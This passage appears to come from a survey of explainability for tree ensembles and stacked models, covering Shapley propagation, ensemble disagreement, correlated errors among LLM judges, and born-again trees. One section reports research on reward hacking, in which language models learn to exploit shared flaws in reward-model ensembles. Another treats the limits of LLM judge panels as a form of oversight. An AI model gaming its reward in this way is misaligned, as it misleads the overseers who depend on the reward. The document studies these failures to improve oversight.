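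A solver of this kind normally returns one reason for a decision, though there may be several. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) describes a patient, Susan, whom a classifier flags as susceptible to a disease. Her age and blood type are enough to produce that result, but so are her age and weight. An auditor who saw only the first reason might wrongly conclude that weight played no part. Ji and Darwiche convert a whole forest into a logical circuit, from which they can list every sufficient reason and all the shortest ways to flip a decision. This takes more computation than finding one reason, and the SAT methods can handle more trees.

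Rejected applicants may care most about the smallest change that would get them the loan. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, report that heuristic methods regularly recommend far more change than necessary, sometimes more than ten times as much. The errors can also vary between applicants, so one may get good advice while another is told they need an extra 10,000 of income when 1,000 would be enough.

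The exact method uses the fact that changing an income can't change a tree ensemble's output unless the change crosses a split. It divides each feature into intervals at the splits and searches over those intervals instead of individual values. The auditor can also rule out impossible advice, such as becoming younger. In a comparison on ten data sets, this method did best overall, but a MaxSAT method was particularly good for forests that count votes.

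### Approximate answers

Approximating an explanation can also be too hard in the worst case. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can guarantee a small percentage error in the Shapley values of rules like the bank's "lend if any of these is satisfied". Even deciding which of two features has the larger Shapley value is intractable. Both results apply to voting ensembles, because a vote can represent any such set of rules.

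But a percentage error is a strict standard when the true value is close to zero. If a fixed margin of error is good enough, the auditor can use random sampling. Each draw takes a random order of the features and a random background applicant, and records how the decision changes when the feature is added to those before it in the order. Each result is −1, 0 or 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 draws are enough to estimate a feature's interventional value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many trees or features there are. Sampling can show that income mattered much more than age, but it may not separate two features whose values are nearly equal.

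### Hard for a computer or hard for a person

A model's computational interpretability can differ sharply from how easily people can understand it. Nobody could read a single tree with 10,000 leaves, yet it counts as easy on four of the five questions. A pair of scorecards with very long weights counts as hard, even though an auditor could see at a glance what both do. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports similar results for trees and their ensembles, and warns against drawing immediate practical conclusions from them.

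An exact explanation may also be of little use. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a common criticism that sufficient reasons can become very long or uninformative because they must hold for every possible input. Those inputs include the 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. If the bank's ensemble would reverse its decision only for such an applicant, the reason has to include age or credit history, even if that feature makes no difference for any real customer.

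A reason that almost always holds may serve people better, and it is easy to test. If an auditor draws 10,000 random applicants who share the listed features, and they all get the same decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of the group. This guarantee covers only the population the auditor sampled, so someone again has to choose a background.

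## Stacking: tracing a prediction through a model that reads other models

A bank that averages three credit scores fixes in advance how much each one counts. In a stack, the meta-model learns this from data, and the result can be far more complicated than a weighted average. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) calls stacking a widely used technique in credit risk, but criticizes most meta-models for showing little of how they weight the models they combine.

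### Training on out-of-fold predictions

A meta-model learns from the members' predictions, which have to be for cases the members weren't trained on. A member that has memorised its training loans predicts them almost perfectly, so a meta-model trained on those predictions would give that member far too much weight.

The usual solution is out-of-fold prediction. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used it on 32,581 loan applications. They kept 6,517 for testing and divided the rest into five parts, or folds. They trained each of five members (four boosted-tree models and a neural network) on four folds to predict defaults in the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had predictions. Each of these applicants then had five predictions, all from models that were not trained on that applicant's loan. They trained a small neural network, the meta-model,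 to combine the five into one. For new applicants, they averaged the predictions from the five versions of each member, so one decision uses 25 trained models and the meta-model.

Because the meta-model's inputs are other models' outputs, an explanation of its predictions can refer only to those outputs. *A Novel Explainable Attention-Based Meta-Learning Framework for Imbalanced Brain Stroke Prediction* (2025) reports that the most important feature in its predictions is "RF Probability", the output of a random forest, which does not explain why a patient's risk is high.

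*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) offers doctors two kinds of explanation for its diagnoses of a heart-valve defect. One gives Shapley values for the ten outputs of the five member models, and the other maps the image regions that influenced each model. Neither shows how much a region affected the final diagnosis.

### Why the members' explanations no longer average

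If the meta-model is linear, the rule for averages still works, and an auditor can multiply each member's attributions by its weight and add them up. *Predicting Multiple Traits of Rice and Cotton Across Varieties and Regions* (2026) and *Identification of maize kernel varieties based on interpretable ensemble algorithms* (2025) both do this. A non-linear meta-model has no fixed weights, so the rule doesn't work there.

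The preprint *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) tests three ways of combining five neural networks trained on US health survey data to predict mortality. A plain average outperformed every individual network, a logistic regression outperformed the average, and boosted trees outperformed both. The logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. In the boosted trees, however, a high prediction from one of those two networks lowered the final prediction. A symptom that raised this network's estimate of the risk of death could therefore lower the stack's estimate, and an explanation of the network alone would get the direction of the symptom's effect wrong.

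Some designs make such interactions more likely. The meta-model in *CORE-STACK+* (2026) receives the members' predictions along with twelve summaries of them, such as their mean multiplied by their standard deviation. A small network weights the summaries separately for each case. One member's effect on the output then depends on how much the others disagree.

Researchers still often explain a stack by explaining its members. Chowdhury and Al Imtihan (2026), in *CyberShield analytics*, used a boosted-tree meta-model to combine nine members for detecting network attacks, then applied three attribution methods to "representative" members. The methods agreed on the main features, but their agreement can't show how the meta-model uses the members' outputs. *A stacked ensemble machine learning model for the prediction of pentavalent 3 vaccination dropout in East Africa* (2025) focuses on the best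 member. Pratama and Tseng object that such attributions "describe a model that is not the one making the decision".

### Passing credit back through the chain

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, developed a method called G-DeepSHAP that works backwards from the final output. It compares the applicant, x, with a single baseline case, b. First it explains the meta-model, which gives each member's output a credit ψₘ. Then it explains each member separately, which divides the change in that member's output among the input features. Finally, it rescales the second set of credits to match the first:

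φᵢ = Σₘ φᵢ(fₘ) · ψₘ / (fₘ(x) − fₘ(b))

Here φᵢ(fₘ) is feature i's share of the change in member m's output. The fraction is the credit per unit of change, and it is set to zero if the member's output didn't change. The method repeats the calculation for many baselines and averages the results.

Suppose the meta-model multiplies two scores. Between the baseline and our applicant, the first score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second from 0.5 to 0.9, so the output rises by 0.62, from 0.10 to 0.72. The change in the first score adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 if it happens before the change in the second, and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if it happens after. The first score's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.42, and the second score's is the remaining 0.20.

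Suppose income explains 0.40 of the 0.60 change in the first score, and credit history explains the rest. Each unit of change in this score gets 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7 of credit, so income gets 0.28 and credit history gets 0.14. Together with the second score's 0.20, the credits still add up to 0.62.

If each score is a simple sum over its own separate features, these are exactly the Shapley values of the whole system, but in general the method is only approximate. Suppose the meta-model instead returns 1 when the first score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Income alone raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6, which passes the threshold, while credit history alone raises it only to 0.4. The true Shapley values are 1 for income and 0 for credit history, because credit history never changes the result. Propagation would still attribute a third of the result to credit history, because it counts every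 part of the score's change equally.

The error can be much larger when two effects almost cancel. If income adds 0.30 to a score and credit history subtracts 0.29, the score might rise from 0.49 to 0.50 and just reach the threshold. The output then rises by 1, so each effect is multiplied by 1 / 0.01 = 100, and income is assigned +30 and credit history −29. Averaging over many baselines makes these errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them, and boosted trees are built from thresholds of this kind.

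Chen and colleagues acknowledge that G-DeepSHAP is biased, but prove that it is exact when every model in the chain is linear. For neural networks, even the first step is approximate. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports that all the fast methods for deep models are biased. Chen and colleagues recommend G-DeepSHAP for debugging and finding scientific leads, and suggest slower exact methods or readable models for high-stakes decisions, where feasible.

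### Speed and accuracy in tests

The main advantage of G-DeepSHAP is speed, because the alternatives treat the chain as one black box and run it on many altered inputs. In one experiment, a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits and passed them to boosted trees, which recognised zeros with 99.8% accuracy. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the black-box methods. Chen and colleagues then took the 10% of pixels given the most credit, replaced them with average values, and measured how much the prediction changed. G-DeepSHAP did better on this test than two popular methods, KernelSHAP and LIME, and about as well as a third, IME.

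The last stage in the chain can also be a formula that measures the model's error, which lets an auditor investigate which inputs cause mistakes. In a test of G-DeepSHAP, researchers changed patients' weights from kilograms to pounds in four years of a health survey. The error attributions showed that weight was causing misclassifications among patients who had died, but the problem was not clearly visible among survivors. G-DeepSHAP was about a hundred times faster than the alternatives in this test.

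*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes an earlier version of the method, which did slightly better than sampling when a neural network fed into boosted trees. With a fixed set of baselines, its results are also the same on every run, while sampling results vary.

### When each model belongs to a different company

A bank often buys a credit score from another company and feeds it into its own model. The black-box methods would need to run both models on thousands of altered applicant records, which the companies may not allow. With propagation, each company explains only its own model. The bank calculates how much each bought score contributed to its prediction and sends that amount to the company that produced the score. That company divides the amount among its own inputs and sends the result back.

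Chen and colleagues simulated this with applications for home-equity loans. A "fraud" model used three of the 22 features, and a "credit score" network used nine. The bank's boosted trees used the other ten and the two scores. An explanation of the bank's model alone showed mainly that the two scores mattered a great deal. Propagating the explanation back through the other two models showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. In a test that replaced the five most important features, the method was competitive with the best black-box methods and several orders of magnitude faster.

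One of these findings looks strange, because a low number of months since the last missed payment counted in the applicant's favour. This is probably because the data set uses negative codes for people who have never missed a payment, which gives them the lowest values. Even an explanation in terms of the original features can mislead someone who doesn't know how the data were coded.

The simulation also leaves some practical questions open. One team held all three models and trained them all, including the "fraud" model, to predict repayment. The preprint indicates that the bank's model learned from the other two models' scores for the same applicants those models had trained on, without out-of-fold prediction. This may have exaggerated the scores' importance.

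Real companies would have to agree on a shared set of baselines. Because the method rescales credit separately for each baseline, a bank using 100 baselines, as in the simulation, would have to send 100 credits per score for each applicant. It could check that the returned credits add up to what it sent, but not that the company divided them honestly. In the worked example, a company could falsely report 0.10 for income and 0.32 for credit history, and the total would still be 0.42. Only someone with access to the company's model could detect this.

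Propagation also stops at any score whose owner doesn't take part. In Pratama and Tseng's data, one input is the lender's own loan grade, which already reflects the applicant's past defaults. Past defaults had one of the largest weights in a simple logistic regression but ranked 16th of 17 features in the stack, because the stack got the same information from the grade. A rejected applicant might therefore never learn that an old default had hurt their application.

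### Correlated members, baselines and inputs that arrive twice

Members trained on the same data tend to agree. In Pratama and Tseng's stack, two members shared on average 8.6 of their ten most important features. But to explain the meta-model, propagation combines one member's output for the applicant with another member's output for the baseline. If two members nearly always agree, the meta-model was trained on almost no cases where one gave 0.9 and the other 0.1, so its output for that pair could be almost anything.

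Correlation between members also makes each member's credit hard to interpret. If a linear meta-model gives two near-identical members weights of 5 and −4, and both scores rise by 0.2, the members get credits of +1.0 and −0.8. An auditor might see a sharp conflict between two models that agree. These credits mostly cancel when traced back to the input features, so the feature credits are more trustworthy here than the member credits.

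The choice of baseline affects every stage of the chain. In the multiplication example, if the second score had already been 0.9 in the baseline, the first score would get all the credit for a rise of 0.54. Chen and colleagues recommend baselines of similar age and the same gender. When they compared a 74-year-old man with older men instead of the general population, physical activity mattered much more to his predicted mortality. A baseline matched on age and gender may help a patient, but it would hide age or gender discrimination from a bank's auditor.

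Some meta-models also read the raw inputs, as in *NFEmbed* (2025), which predicts enzyme activity. Income can then affect the output directly as well as through the members' scores. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that interventional values represent only direct effects, so an explanation of the meta-model alone would miss income's effect through the members' scores. *Shapley Chains* (2023) separates direct from indirect effects in chains where each model reads the raw inputs and all earlier predictions. In such a chain, an input can affect the fourth model's output by one direct route and seven indirect ones, and a tenth model would have 511 indirect routes.

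Propagation can add the routes together, but it treats the raw input and the score as if they could vary independently. Suppose high income and a good credit history each add 0.5 to a score that starts at 0, and the meta-model raises an alarm if income is high but the score is below 0.5. No applicant can trigger this alarm, because a high income alone brings the score to 0.5. Yet propagation gives income +0.25 and credit history −0.25 when it compares an applicant who has both with one who has neither.

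### Explaining the whole stack at once

An auditor who can run every model can avoid these propagation errors by changing the raw inputs and rerunning the whole stack. As Sarpong and Commey note, sampling random orders of the features gives unbiased estimates of the Shapley values. Pratama and Tseng explained their stack this way for 100 applicants, using 200 others as the background sample.

They then compared these results with LIME's, which come from fitting a simple linear model to the stack's outputs for slightly altered applicants. The two methods had eight of their ten most important features in common, but in a different order, and LIME's top feature ranked only 11th by Shapley value. They also report that income raised the predicted risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the rest, and call this unstable. But the sign depends on how an applicant's income compares with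 the background, so an even split isn't evidence of instability.

Finally, they had a small language model from 2023 turn the attributions into a written explanation. In the one case they checked, an applicant with an income of 92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount. The language model left out the size of the loan, which was by far the most important factor, and wrote that age, income and the purpose of the loan raised the risk, when the attributions showed that all three lowered it. A single case can't show how often this happens, but a program could have caught these errors by comparing the explanation with the attributions.

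*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) builds explanations into the stack by giving the meta-model the members' Shapley values instead of their predictions. With a support vector machine as the meta-model, this was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 of 17 classification data sets, and better on 11 of 12 regression data sets. The paper describes the result as inherently explainable, but its evidence is a qualitative judgement that the important features match what experts expect. With five members and 17 features, the meta-model would have 85 inputs, such as "income's effect on model B", and it could still reverse or ignore any of them.

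## What agreement and disagreement among members tell an overseer

Having several members makes an ensemble harder to explain, but it also gives an overseer several answers to the same question. The overseer can compare them without knowing the right answer, which is useful to a bank that may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays.

### What the spread of predictions proves

Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models predict 8, 11 and 14. Their average is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The models' squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. The predictions' squared distances from the average are 9, 0 and 9, and their mean, 6, is the spread. Subtracting the spread from the models' mean squared error gives the squared error of the average, 7 − 6 = 1.

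The same subtraction works for any numbers. If y is the truth and F is the average, we can write each member's error as (y − F) − (fₘ − F) and square it:

(y − fₘ)² = (y − F)² + (fₘ − F)² − 2(y − F)(fₘ − F)

When we average this over the members, the last term disappears, because the distances fₘ − F add up to zero. Rearranging gives

(y − F)² = (1/n) Σₘ (y − fₘ)² − (1/n) Σₘ (fₘ − F)²

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for unequal weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1.

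The average's error can't be negative, so the members' mean error must be at least as large as the spread. An overseer who sees predictions of 8, 11 and 14 therefore knows that their mean error is at least 6, whatever the truth is. But the spread sets no upper limit on the error. If the truth were 20, the spread would still be 6, while the members' mean error would be 87 and the average's error 81. Three predictions of 11 would have a spread of zero and could be wrong by any amount.

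### Deep ensembles and unfamiliar inputs

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) popularized disagreement as a warning signal for neural networks. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the predictions. The training data make the members' predictions similar on familiar inputs, but nothing in the data forces them to agree on an unfamiliar input, so their predictions there should vary more.

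Ensemble members often disagree more when the input is degraded. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), disagreement within an image-recognition ensemble rose from 0.037 on ordinary photos to 0.176 on heavily corrupted ones. On the corrupted photos, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate than one network of the same size (57.5% against 55.8%), but it was less overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.21 against 0.32.

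Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether one larger network could do the same. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty about their own predictions and the disagreement between members. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images. But among images on which the members were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones, so it added little to what the members' own uncertainty already showed. Four small networks and one larger network also improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones.

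These results cover neural networks that classify images, and Abe and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to random forests. They also admit that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo's *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). They used a version of the identity above to divide the members' avoidable error into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that remains after averaging. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the second shrinks faster, so disagreement reflects a growing share of the avoidable error. In one family whose members differ only in their random seed, their formulas imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. In larger models, disagreement also predicted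 errors better than a single model's own uncertainty did, which is evidence against Abe and colleagues' first finding. However, that test treated a bigger model's predictions as the truth, so it could not detect mistakes the bigger model shared with the members.

Abe and colleagues' other finding has held up better. Most of the language-model ensembles predicted text less accurately than one larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training computation. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and some ensembles overtook the larger model on specialised material such as chess games and music notation.

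Disagreement is a much weaker signal when members have too much in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully separate models. Developers often share training in this way to save money, by adapting one pretrained model several times. Separately trained members can also be too similar. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested networks that process data such as molecules and road maps. The members' predictions were so similar that an ensemble of five raised the probability of the correct class by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image studies. The benefit was no greater on unfamiliar data.

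*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution in judging uncertainty by how much members disagree. If training completely determines the prediction, the members agree even where the data leave the answer in doubt. Otherwise, the amount of disagreement depends on how widely the engineers spread the random starting points. The same level of disagreement can therefore mean different things in two ensembles, so an auditor has to calibrate it on cases with known answers.

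Comparing models built by different developers can work better than relying on one model's confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how unlikely one language model's answer was according to a second model. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and mathematics, this detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used language models to translate software. The team found their first silent error, a wrong translation that had passed the checks, only because they tried a second model to save money and it disagreed.

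### The same applicant after retraining

Disagreement can also show how much a decision depends on chance. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained hundreds of neural networks on each of seven data sets, most of them about credit, income or medicine. For each data set, one group of networks differed only in the random seed, and another differed only in which single training example was left out. They then drew 24 networks at a time and compared every pair.

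On a small set of German credit data, 57% of the people in the test received different predictions from at least two of the 24 networks with different seeds. Removing a single training example produced different predictions for 26%. On the other six data sets, the figure for different seeds was between 4% and 10%.

The explanations varied even more. Black and colleagues used a simple attribution method that measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature. When they applied it to two networks' outputs for the same German applicant, the lists of the five most important features overlapped by only 27% on average. For comparison, the lists for two randomly chosen applicants overlapped by 20% when both came from the same network. A rejected applicant could therefore get a very different list of reasons if the bank retrained its model, even if the decision stayed the same.

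Their remedy, the selective ensemble, takes a vote and applies a standard statistical test. It abstains if a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven more than 5% of the time. With ten members, a 9–1 vote passes, at 2%, but an 8–2 vote fails, at 11%. With five members, even a unanimous vote fails, at 6%, so the ensemble always abstains.

No two selective ensembles gave opposite answers in these tests, but an abstention didn't count as a disagreement, so even the five-member ensembles that always abstained got a perfect score. The abstention rates are therefore more useful. With ten members trained from different seeds, the ensembles abstained on 29% of the German applicants and on 3% to 6% of cases elsewhere. With 20 members, the rates fell to 17% for the German applicants and 1% to 4% elsewhere.

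The method guarantees at most a 5% chance of giving a different answer from most retrained networks. The majority can still be wrong, and ensembling barely changed accuracy on the German data.

Averaging in ordinary ensembles also made the explanations more stable, roughly doubling the agreement between attributions on the main measures. Abstaining helped further where the networks disagreed a lot. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explains part of the instability. If income and savings carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on income and another on savings. Averaging over many models gives both features similar credit, which is more stable but may not show which one matters more.

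Opposite attributions can cancel out in an average, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting how much each attribution varies across models, or how often each feature ranks near the top. Ensembling may also benefit some groups of applicants more than others, which an overall stability figure would not show.

### Reward models that fail together

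Suppose every member's error has a shared part, b, and a private part that is independent of the others, averages zero and has variance σ². The expected squared error of an average of n members is then

b² + σ²/n

With b = 2 and σ = 3, the expected error is 5 for nine members and 4.01 for 900, since adding members reduces only the private part. The spread doesn't depend on b, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the distances between them unchanged.

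This is a serious problem for reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to get high scores, and it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. If the reward models in an ensemble share a weakness, training can teach the language model to exploit it, so an error that was rare in ordinary answers becomes common.

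*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports experiments in which ensembles almost always beat a single reward model. When 25% of the preference labels were noisy, averaging the members' scores could still lead to answers that scored well but were worse. Using the lowest score from any member, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented this when the system picked the highest-scoring of many answers. When the language model was trained on the scores, these methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

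Those experiments used another reward model in place of human judgement. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used preferences from people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. It tested ensembles of reward models that shared their initial training and ensembles of models that didn't, and found several real reward hacks that neither kind prevented. A penalty for disagreement can't help when every member gives the same bad answer a high score.

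Panels of language models have the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their verdicts served as its training reward. The model's accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes in two collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from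 different companies and had different designs.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where the models agreed because the question was flawed. Shared errors on tempting options still matter to an overseer, because real cases can be misleading too.

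Choosing models from different developers helps less than we might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' hidden states, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when they read the hidden states another way. A more accurate second checker may therefore help more than one from a different family.

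### Reading a unanimous verdict

Correlated errors reduce the number of independent opinions in a panel. A standard formula for the effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

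The judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, well above the panel's overall accuracy of 72%, so unanimity was evidence that a verdict was right. But an overseer who assumed the judges were independent and multiplied their error rates together would have expected unanimous verdicts to be right 99.99% of the time.

A panel's effective number of judges doesn't measure its accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models equivalent to 3.8 judges. An overseer should therefore measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong on a sample of cases with trusted answers. That error rate may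 not hold for different kinds of cases. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel was unanimously wrong on only about 2% of 198 science questions, but all of those errors were in physics and chemistry and came from shared conventions or rules of thumb.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no trusted answers. The overseer separately asks both models two contradictory questions, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must both be wrong about the same one. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both marked as true were false, and an overseer using the check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses cases where both models answer both questions wrongly, because those answers are consistent, so passing it doesn't show that the models are right.

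Majority voting can also hide disagreement that would be a useful warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. At least one model was therefore right in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. No one could have identified that model from the vote alone, but a lawyer with a record of the split would have known which answers to check.

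## Replacing a blend with a readable model, or building it to be readable

A bank that can't explain its ensemble could replace it by converting it into one readable model that makes the same decisions, training a simpler model to imitate it, or building a new system from parts that people can read.

### Turning a forest into one tree

A single decision tree can reproduce any vote of trees exactly, but it may have to be very large. Suppose five small trees each test for one warning sign, such as missed payments or high debt, and the bank rejects anyone with at least three of the five signs. Together these trees have ten leaves. A single tree has to test for the signs one after another until three are found present or three absent, which takes 20 leaves. With 21 signs and a majority of 11, the small trees have 42 leaves in total, and the smallest equivalent single tree has 705,432.

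Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent tree. It collects every threshold at which any tree in the forest splits. These thresholds divide all possible applicants into boxes, and the forest gives everyone in a box the same answer. For a region R made of several boxes, the algorithm tries each threshold as the next question and keeps the one that leads to the shallowest tree:

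depth(R) = 1 + min over thresholds of max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

A region where the forest always gives the same prediction has depth 0 and becomes a leaf. The algorithm stores each result so that it never solves the same region twice. Another version minimises the number of leaves instead of the depth. The problem is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches the forest.

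Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six data sets. The table gives the average number of leaves.

| Data set | Forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Exact tree, least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
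| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 227 | 567 | 33 |

On the credit data, the exact tree makes the same decisions as the forest with fewer leaves, so a bank could switch to it. The breast cancer tree has 890 leaves, too many for anyone to take in. But a doctor following just one patient through the shallowest version needs at most about 13 questions, compared with up to 30 in the forest.

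A small exact tree also avoids most of the computing problems that Bassan and colleagues found in votes of trees, because the bank does the hard computation only once, when it converts the forest.

Many of the leaves cover people who can't exist, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every split that had no training cases on one side, which cut the average number of leaves to 33. Average accuracy fell only from 0.804 to 0.803. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but it may treat a new applicant differently than the forest would, and the similar accuracy figures don't show how often that happens.

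The forests in these tests were small, with at most 20 trees, while Izza and Marques-Silva got their best results with 100. A faster version of the algorithm produces trees that still match the forest exactly but have about 20% more leaves than necessary. It took less than a minute on a data set with 50 features and over 130,000 cases.

### How a 95% match can give the wrong reasons

If the exact tree is too large, the bank can settle for a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the ensemble. The usual method is to label many cases with the ensemble's decisions and train one small tree on them. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the ensemble:

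fidelity = (number of cases where s(x) = F(x)) / (number of cases)

Here s is the surrogate and F is the ensemble. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a high-fidelity surrogate also copies the ensemble's mistakes.

Suppose the ensemble rejects 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, all because they missed two or more payments. The surrogate also rejects 1,000, but because their incomes are below 20,000. Both models reject 750 of the same people, and each rejects 250 whom the other doesn't. They therefore agree on 9,500 of the 10,000 applicants, which gives a fidelity of 95%.

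Yet the surrogate doesn't give the right reason for any of the 1,000 rejections. For 750 of them, it gives low income as the reason, although a pay rise wouldn't get those applicants the loan. For the other 250, it predicts approval.

A surrogate trained on the full loan file would easily find a rule this simple. But a real ensemble's rule may be too complicated for a small tree to reproduce, and the tree may then use a correlated feature instead.

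The 95% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because a surrogate that approved everybody would match the ensemble 90% of the time. An auditor can learn more from the 75% agreement among rejected applicants. To test whether income affected a decision, the auditor can raise the income in that applicant's file and run the ensemble again.

### Whether the bank needs the blend

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes, which she says is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Her case is strongest for tabular data (named facts such as income and age), where simple models often perform as well as complex ones. When they do, a blend makes decisions harder to explain without improving them. *The Secrets of Machine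 Learning* (2019) takes the same position, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people never try to build a readable model.

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) reports results that support both sides. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. For the two error rows, lower is better.

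| Task | Linear or logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving (AUC) | 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.851 |
| Breast cancer (AUC) | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Credit fraud (AUC) | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Credit scores (error) | 4.34 | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| Shop sales (error) | 1,499 | 568 | 458 |

The simple model performed almost as well on the first three tasks but clearly worse on the other two. In forecasting, a single linear regression beat all four neural networks in 17 of 18 comparisons on three of the time-series data sets.

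A bank can use a model that is more accurate than linear regression and easier to understand than a neural network. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and people can inspect each curve. On the credit scores, it reduced the error from linear regression's 4.34 to 3.49, which is only 5% larger than the neural network's error. On shop sales, however, it did no better than linear regression.

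The born-again trees also give Rudin some support. Vidal and colleagues chose data sets on which forests clearly beat single trees trained in the usual way. Yet their pruned trees for credit and reoffending, with only 16 and 31 leaves, matched the forests' accuracy to three decimal places. So small, accurate trees existed that the usual training method had missed. Vidal and colleagues needed a forest to find them, so an ensemble may help build a readable model even if the bank never uses the ensemble to make decisions.

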